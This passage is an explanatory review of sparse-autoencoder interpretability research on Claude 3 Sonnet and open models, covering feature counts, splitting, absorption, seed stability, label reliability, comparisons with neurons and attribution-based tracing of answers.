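The researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the middle layer alone contains. They had no estimate of the total, and didn't know how they would recognise a complete set or whether it made sense to ask for one. Chris Olah, a member of the team, gave a rough argument for the size of the gap in notes that Anthropic published in July 2024. The largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also holds information about small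 coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features. Olah called the missing features a kind of dark matter, because they may be the vast majority but each is so rare that researchers may never be able to extract them.

The argument assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, and the New York example shows why this might not be so. A model could store thousands of places as combinations of far fewer features. In that case, we couldn't reliably estimate the number of features Claude has from the number of things it knows.

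A full inventory of the features in every layer was impractical because the team expected it to take more compute than training Sonnet had. They suggested two ways to reduce this. One was to make autoencoders more efficient to run, for example by using a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. The other was to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using information about which parts of an activation affect the model's output.

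### Neighbourhoods and splitting

Templeton and colleagues also compared the directions of features using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Features with similar directions usually had related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and features for tourist attractions in other parts of the world, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

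The features near an immunology feature formed clusters. One cluster concerned weakened immune systems. Features for specific diseases, and then for the organs involved in immunity, lay in one direction from it, and features for antibodies and vaccines lay in another. Features for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster far from the medical ones.

In these maps, the 1M dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the 4M dictionary had two in its place, and the 34M dictionary had eleven narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this pattern, called feature splitting, in a one-layer model. But some features were new. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, and none of the nearest features in the 1M dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

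A larger dictionary both divides old features and adds new ones. It is harder to tell whether it also keeps the features the smaller one found. Shortly after the report appeared, an outside researcher took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the 1M dictionary and found related features for only 7 of them in the list from the 34M dictionary. The researcher took this as evidence that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features, and worried that chance might decide whether it finds an important one. Another reader replied that the lists were never meant to be exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the 34M dictionary would find at least some of the other 15. The reply seems right, because the researcher compared Anthropic's selections from the two dictionaries rather than the full dictionaries. But the worry about consistency was still reasonable, and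 later work tested it on open models.

### Are the features basic units?

If dictionaries were converging on a fixed list of basic features, a larger one should contain everything in the smaller one plus whatever the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the new feature duplicates it.

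In GPT-2, features from a larger dictionary tended to reduce the error when added to a smaller one if their cosine similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

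Some of the other features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Under the loss used to train Sonnet's autoencoders, two perpendicular features at strength 1 have a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, which is 29% less. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, but its features don't represent colour and shape separately.

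To see whether real features are combinations like this, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The second autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

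"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size to suit the task. But the second autoencoder, which was trained to break the first one's feature directions into parts, explained only 55% of the variance in those directions, so the parts it found may not fully account for a feature such as the one for Einstein. The paper also didn't test dictionaries anywhere near as large as those trained on Sonnet.

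### Absorption

The same preference for fewer active features can make a feature that looks reliable miss some cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied what happens when one concept always comes with another. A dictionary could activate two features on the word "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. Training favors adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the letter feature inactive, because this gives an equally good reconstruction with one active feature instead of two. The letter feature then means "starts with S, except for short", and it may have many more exceptions.

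They first produced the effect with invented data. They placed four concepts at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four features and an L1 penalty. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the first feature no longer responded when the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of both concepts' directions.

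They then studied Gemma 2 2B using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The model had to name the first letter of a word, so the right answer was always known. For comparison, they fitted linear probes, which are directions learned from labelled examples. In one dictionary, a feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the letter feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

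Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the answer. After the S component was removed from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This shows that the model was getting the letter from the "short" feature.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they had trained with an L1 penalty like the one used for Sonnet's dictionaries. They think they undercounted absorption, because they ignored cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is only weakened.

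Nobody has measured absorption in the Sonnet dictionaries, and spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy. But many concepts are nested in the same way, such as a landmark within its city. A broad feature in the 34M dictionary may not activate on exactly the cases that also have a specific feature. A larger dictionary can therefore make a broad concept harder to track, even though it covers more concepts in total.

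### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features were simply there to be found, autoencoders trained with different seeds should find nearly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and saw the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

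In a small model, Pythia-160M, the two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features, they shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run was active on fragments of words.

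The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, so it may be low for Sonnet's large dictionaries. However, these were TopK autoencoders, and those with an L1 penalty, like Sonnet's, agreed more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained many autoencoders of each type on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often a feature reappeared under other seeds with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only the decoder directions.

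| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

Sonnet's dictionaries are of the first type, which is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. However, larger dictionaries tend to be less stable, and Sonnet's largest has about 2,000 times as many features as those in the table. Templeton and colleagues described only one dictionary of each size, so their results can't show how much the features would differ in a second run.

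Features that do not reappear across runs also seem to matter less. In 96 TopK runs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they were active. The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space, although their individual directions differed.

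A test with synthetic data shows how features can differ between runs. The test used 80 concepts, each with its own direction, and 20 more whose directions all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, and each run learns one of them. More training helped only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setup, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

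Too little training is a separate problem that the loss doesn't show. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the dictionaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of their features had a strict match in the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data did not reliably reduce absorption. Templeton and colleagues used the loss to decide how long to train their largest dictionary, but the loss may have levelled off well before the features settled.

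### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may need several directions rather than one. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, an example of what researchers call a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues asked whether manifolds could use up the capacity of a large dictionary. When they trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, because each feature could cover a shorter stretch of the circle. A dictionary might therefore use thousands of features on one common manifold and miss rarer concepts.

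Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ features cover it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

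With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of a 100-million-feature dictionary, which found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues left open whether real dictionaries behave this way, but their best evidence suggests that they don't. The runaway covering occurred when every point was equally far from the centre. When they let that distance vary, which they think is more realistic, the autoencoders stopped at about two features per dimension. In Gemma Scope, few features had the nearly identical directions that a finely covered manifold would produce. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two possibilities in a more general theory, where a compact group of features can span the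 whole manifold or many features can each cover a small part of it.

Sonnet's frequency curves don't show whether manifolds use most of the dictionary's features. The frequency a concept needed to get a feature fell roughly as $1/N$, which the model predicts if concepts follow Zipf's law and manifolds use few features. But if frequencies fall more steeply than Zipf's law and manifolds use most of the features, the same equations give a threshold proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. For a $\beta$ of 0.05, the two predictions would differ by only about 13% between the smallest and the largest dictionary.

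## Whether the features mean what their labels say

A person or, often, a language model labels a feature by reading the passages where the feature is most active and writing a short description of what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the concept in such a description is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, which they called specificity. They also checked whether changing the feature's activation changes Sonnet's output in the way the description suggests.

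Neither test covers sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a collection of text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge 1,000 times, and a feature is active on 300 of those mentions and nowhere else. Its specificity is perfect, but its sensitivity is only 30%. (Elsewhere in machine learning, these two quantities usually go by the names precision and recall.)

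### Scoring four features

Bricken and colleagues had measured specificity for features that match a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script, where a program can check whether the concept is present. That doesn't work for a concept like neuroscience. For Sonnet, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, to compare each feature's description with the text that activated it and give a score:

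| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the activating text, or related to the text around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the activating text |

The researchers chose four features with straightforward meanings and drew about 1,000 activations of each from the autoencoders' training text. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain sciences came from the 34M dictionary. The other two came from the 1M dictionary and were for popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, and transit infrastructure, which included trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. The researchers also checked some of the scores by hand.

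Strong activations scored well for all four features, but the scores fell as the activations got weaker. The strongest activations of the bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

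Templeton and colleagues gave several possible reasons for this. A weak activation might reflect uncertainty in Sonnet's processing about whether the concept is present, or it might mean that the text is about something related. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, overlapping directions in Sonnet might interfere with each other, or the description might be slightly wrong. The team wasn't too concerned, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They had also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

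The team picked these features because they were easy to score, so the results show that clearly interpretable features exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

### Most activations are weak

The outside researcher who had compared Anthropic's lists of safety-related features also objected to the labels. A feature is weakly active far more often than it is strongly active. Using Anthropic's own scores, the researcher argued that a typical token that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge, so the label describes only the strongest activations. The steering experiments don't settle this objection, because they set the feature to 10 times its maximum activation and so didn't test weak activations.

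A reader replied that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on 100 tokens. On 60 tokens unrelated to the label, its activation is 5% of the maximum. On another 30 it is 30%, and on the last 10, all clear cases of the label, it is 90%. The median activation is then on an unrelated token, but the unrelated tokens account for only 14% of the total activation.

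The same reader agreed that weak activations can't be ignored. If a later part of the model adds the bridge feature to several others, someone who understands only the strong activations will misread every case where the bridge feature contributes a little.

Burget would trust a feature only above roughly 30% to 40% of its maximum activation, a level it seldom reaches when active. He called the features "leaky" because they were active on irrelevant text and unexpectedly weak on some relevant text. Joseph Bloom answered that the information inside the model could itself be messy, so bad measurement might not be the cause. Either way, a list of the features active on a token can mislead a reader unless it also gives their strengths.

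### Other languages, images and missed cases

As a basic check on sensitivity, the team ran Sonnet on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. After they removed any English in parentheses, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary in every example.

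All four features were also active on relevant images, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. This is good evidence that the bridge feature isn't tied to particular words. But the check using the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is weak evidence about passing mentions, because that sentence is about as clear a reference to the bridge as possible.

Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons for not measuring sensitivity more rigorously. First, they would have needed an unbiased sample of text about each concept, which is hard to generate. If a language model writes the text, for example, the sample will contain the examples that model is most likely to produce. Second, a feature may represent something narrower than its label. A feature labeled "bridges" that really represents suspension bridges would miss many passages about bridges, but only because the label is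 too broad. The more abstract the concept, the harder it is to tell whether the feature is insensitive or the label is too broad.

The published examples showed signs of missed cases. Burget noticed that a feature labeled "Rwanda" wasn't active on the word "Rwanda" at all, and that one for Margaret Thatcher responded inconsistently to parts of her name. However, he found a feature for Abraham Lincoln remarkably clean, even where the tokenizer had split the name in different ways. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues later found in open models, is one way a feature can miss cases that its label should cover.

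In August 2024, Anthropic described two further tests. The team had often seen a feature activate on one text but not on another that seemed to fit its label equally well. A "flower" feature might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. For the first test, a language model wrote pairs of sentences for about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to gaslighting. One sentence contained the concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. The researchers looked for features that were active on only one sentence of a pair, then showed Claude other examples of each feature's activations and asked it to predict which sentence had activated the feature. Wrong answers suggest that the feature, or the usual reading of it, is imprecise.

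In the second test, Claude saw the strongest examples for two features and had to decide which one a new passage would activate. This is difficult when a dictionary contains clusters of features that look alike but activate in different contexts.

Anthropic used these tests to compare autoencoder designs on a medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 260,000 features. The newer designs did better than the standard one, which Sonnet's dictionaries use. The differences among the newer designs were too small to interpret. These tests reveal some failures of sensitivity, but they don't measure how often a feature activates when its concept is present.

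### A feature for errors in code

Code is a good place to test abstract features, because it is usually clear whether a program contains an error. Templeton and colleagues started with a function that misspells the name of one of its inputs:

```
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt

add(1, 2)
```

In Python code with a misspelled name, one feature in the 1M dictionary was active almost continuously from that name onwards. It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It wasn't a general detector of misspellings either, because it stayed inactive on an English sentence with directions to "turn rihgt". It also responded to errors that involve no misspelling, such as dividing by zero or telling a function to repeat a message −1 times. In the training text, it was active on array overflows, assertions that 1 equals 2, and programs that exited with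 an error code.

All of this concerns what activates the feature. To see whether the feature also affects the output, the team clamped it, which means they fixed its activation at a chosen value while Sonnet ran:

| Code in the prompt | Feature's activation | What Sonnet wrote next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the misspelling | Unchanged | A correct error message about the undefined name |
| With the misspelling | −5 times its maximum | 3, the result the code would give without the bug |
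| With the misspelling, plus a prompt for a new line of code | −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the bug |
| Without any bug | 3 times its maximum | A false error message |

The false message was that Python could not add two integers. The team noted that the third result depended on small details of the prompt.

A feature's activation can't naturally fall below zero, so clamping it to −5 times its maximum put Sonnet into a state that the autoencoder never produces on its own. Even so, Sonnet gave a coherent answer, the one that working code would have given. In the discussion of weak activations, one reader had suggested that other features might also carry information about code errors when they are weakly active. If so, that information was not enough for Sonnet to report the bug once the researchers had suppressed the main feature.

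The experiment doesn't show that the feature covers every kind of bug. The team suspected that many features represent different kinds of errors, so a program may still have a bug when this feature is inactive.

### A feature for addition

Another feature in the 1M dictionary was active on the names of functions that add numbers. When a function named "bar" added its inputs, the feature was active on "bar" where the code used it, and when "bar" multiplied them, it wasn't. It even worked when one function called another:

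```
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y

def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)

bar(1, 2)
```

The function "bar" contains no plus sign, but it adds because it calls "foo", which does. The feature was active on the last line of this code, but inactive when "bar" called a function that multiplies. So the feature can't simply be responding to a function's name or to a symbol in its definition, and Sonnet already represents what "bar" does by this point in the model.

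The addition feature was among the ten features with the strongest attribution when the team asked Sonnet to run code that involved an addition function. Attribution is a quick linear estimate of how much a feature contributes to the output. The team also clamped the feature to 5 times its maximum while Sonnet read a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

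The clamping results are convincing partly because they test the labels on a different kind of text. The researchers labeled the two features by looking only at text where they were active, then changed their activations on text where they were inactive. If the labels were wrong, there would be little reason to expect one feature to cause errors in addition and the other to cause false bug reports. But the team selected these two features from about a million, so they needed a random sample to say anything about a typical feature.

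### Features compared with neurons

Templeton and colleagues used random samples to answer a different objection, that there is little point in training an autoencoder if its features are just copies of neurons in earlier MLP layers. They could be copies because every earlier MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the activations of a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers looked at some of these best matches by hand and found that the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common in meaning.

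Scaling Monosemanticity then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features. Features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the 0-to-3 specificity scale. In a separate sample of 50 features and 50 neurons, most of the neurons were active in several unrelated contexts.

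The outside researcher was confused by the correlations because 0.3 seemed very high. If we compared a feature with 240,000 unrelated neurons on 100,000 tokens, roughly the numbers the researcher assumed, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.003$. The largest would be about five times that, or 0.016. The researcher's simulation never reached 0.02. On this view, the features are much more closely related to neurons than chance would predict.

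One reader answered that we should expect this, because some neurons do represent a single concept and a good dictionary ought to find those concepts too. The reader also wondered about the other 18% of features, which would come to nearly 190,000 in the whole dictionary.

For 82% of the features, the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, but a neuron with that correlation explains only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the variance in the feature's activation, which is much too little to use the neuron in place of the feature. Many of the 82% may have even weaker matches. The team checked neurons one at a time, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a few neurons together could reproduce a feature.

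### Dictionaries trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that an autoencoder trained on a network that has learned nothing often still has interpretable features, though one would presumably expect them to be hard to interpret.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with several versions of each with random weights. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, drawing new noise each time so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

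For each autoencoder, the researchers took 100 random features and had the open model Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored little better than chance.

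Heap and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Text is already sparse, and a random network may preserve this structure. If the input vectors are sums of a few directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse strengths $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so an autoencoder can still look for them. A random network may also make its inputs sparser. Experiments with small networks gave some support to both ideas.

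In either case, one would expect features for individual words. A feature that is active only on "bridge" is easy to describe and will score well, even if the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, while in the random models most features were tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

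Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023, and their scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia model, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Sonnet is presumably larger than any of these models, so high automated scores for 100 randomly chosen features don't show that those features reflect anything Sonnet learned. The comparison with neurons has the same weakness, because a dictionary full of single-word features could outscore neurons that respond to mixtures.

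The code-error and addition features do more than detect single words. The addition feature's response to "bar", for example, depends on code elsewhere in the program. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which the trained networks yielded much more meaningful structure than random ones.

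### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with invented data, in which each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. They tested four recent autoencoder designs and gave each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

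When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Sonnet's dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance, which is close to these figures, so that number alone doesn't show that they contain the right features. The bias towards common directions also fits Sonnet's dictionaries, which covered common concepts first. However, the test on invented data didn't include Anthropic's L1 penalty. In their own toy experiment, Heap and colleagues found that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the true directions almost perfectly if it had enough features and the penalty was neither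 too weak nor too strong.

For a test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept the feature directions fixed at random values. The second let each direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust only each feature's activation threshold and decoder direction.

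The version with limited movement did almost as well as a fully trained dictionary. When GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of the features to predict which passages would activate them, it was right 88% of the time for the limited version and 90% for the full one. The limited version was also about as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

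These directions are less random than they sound, though, because training can add a large learned component to every feature. In Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction.

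The stricter versions did worse. With one recent design, explained variance fell from 85% in the full dictionary to 58% with fixed directions and 60% with a fixed encoder. The version with a fixed encoder is the most relevant to labels, because the encoder determines which text activates a feature. Only about 30% of that version's features had a prediction score above 0.7, so most of the features that are easy to label seem to need a trained encoder.

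Korznikov and colleagues searched each dictionary for the single feature that best detected a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. In one comparison, the best features had an average accuracy of 0.70 both in the full dictionary and in the one with fixed random directions, where guessing would give 0.50. They argue that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 12 million alive features, so a feature found by searching for a concept needs further tests on fresh examples. The code-error feature had such tests, but most of the features in Anthropic's lists did not.

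Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and not as a verdict on the method.

### The 2026 case for neurons

The comparison in the Sonnet report assumed that neurons are hard to interpret, and in 2023 the evidence for this looked strong. Bricken and colleagues had scored neurons in their small model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

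Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A weak tool can mislead researchers about what a neuron does. One neuron that responds to text about the *Titanic* also seemed to have unrelated functions, because the tool analyzed only earlier words and the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

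Other neurons seem mixed because they expand during training from one pattern to related ones. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Even the neuron that responds to cats and cars may have a single function. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both.

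The 90% is a rough figure, as Cammarata says himself. It depends on what counts as one function and how far down the list of weak activations one looks. *Media Monitor* also reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

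Tigges and colleagues provided more systematic evidence from another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents wrote descriptions of its neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, and partly random dictionaries scored 88% on a similar one. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. In another harder test, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

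Here too, strong activations were the easiest to describe and had the most effect on the model, so the problem with weak activations isn't unique to autoencoders.

Some of the apparent clarity may come from the type of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. inneratom-ai examined two other models of this type and found that their neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, so much of the selectivity in those two models came from the sorting. It is unclear whether this also holds for the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the router depends much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% estimate.

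Neurons could be easy to interpret even if the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models probably pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers might still need a dictionary to interpret the residual stream, which Anthropic studied.

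Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, pointed out that a label based only on what activates a neuron or feature can miss its effect on the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in two questions that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers only what activates it and doesn't include "John".

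They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning in most layers of the model. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their contribution to the output and could steer models with them about as well as with trained methods.

The 2024 comparison judged Sonnet's neurons by what activates them, so it may have made some look less coherent than they are. Judging features this way can also make different ones look alike. In later work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, for instance, three features all seemed to be about blue. On closer inspection, one wasn't specific to blue,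 either in the text that activated it most strongly or in its effects later in the model.

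## Tracing the steps of an answer through features

A feature's label doesn't show what the feature contributes to a particular answer, and Sonnet may have hundreds of features active on a single token. Templeton and colleagues therefore looked for the features that most affected the model's next word.

### Ablation and attribution

Ablation measures a feature's effect directly. The researchers set the feature to zero on one token, ran the model, and recorded how much the output changed. They measured the output as the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For a question whose answer is Sacramento, they subtracted the logit for "Albany", the wrong capital Sonnet was most likely to name, from the logit for "Sacramento". A feature that raises both logits equally therefore has no effect on this difference.

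Each ablation needs its own run of the model. If a prompt has 13 tokens and 200 features are active on each, ablating them one at a time takes 2,600 runs.

Attribution estimates the same effects much faster. It takes one ordinary run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the logit difference. The gradient gives the rate at which the difference changes as each coordinate of the middle-layer activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ changes. For a feature with activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$,

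$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\Bigl(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\bigl(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}}-\ell_{\text{Albany}}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\ell$ stands for a logit. The dot product is the rate at which the logit difference grows with the feature's activation. If that rate is 0.5 and the activation is 4, the feature's estimated contribution is 2. The same gradient works for every feature on a token, so each extra feature costs only a dot product.

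The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same as the activation falls to zero. Suppose a feature raises the logit difference until its activation reaches 4 and has no further effect above that. At an activation of 10, the rate is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though ablating the feature would change the output. Because of errors like this, the team usually used attribution to choose which features to ablate.

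### John and Kobe Bryant

In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the text ends with "John feels". The team compared the logits for "sad" and "happy". The same two features ranked highest by both ablation and attribution. One responds to people wanting time to themselves and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief and was active on "John feels", although the prompt doesn't mention sadness. Sonnet had therefore begun to infer John's mood by the middle layer. The first feature also affected the answer, which suggests that later layers were still using what John had said.

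The other example was a multi-step question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. California, Los Angeles and the Lakers don't appear in the prompt, so Sonnet had to supply them.

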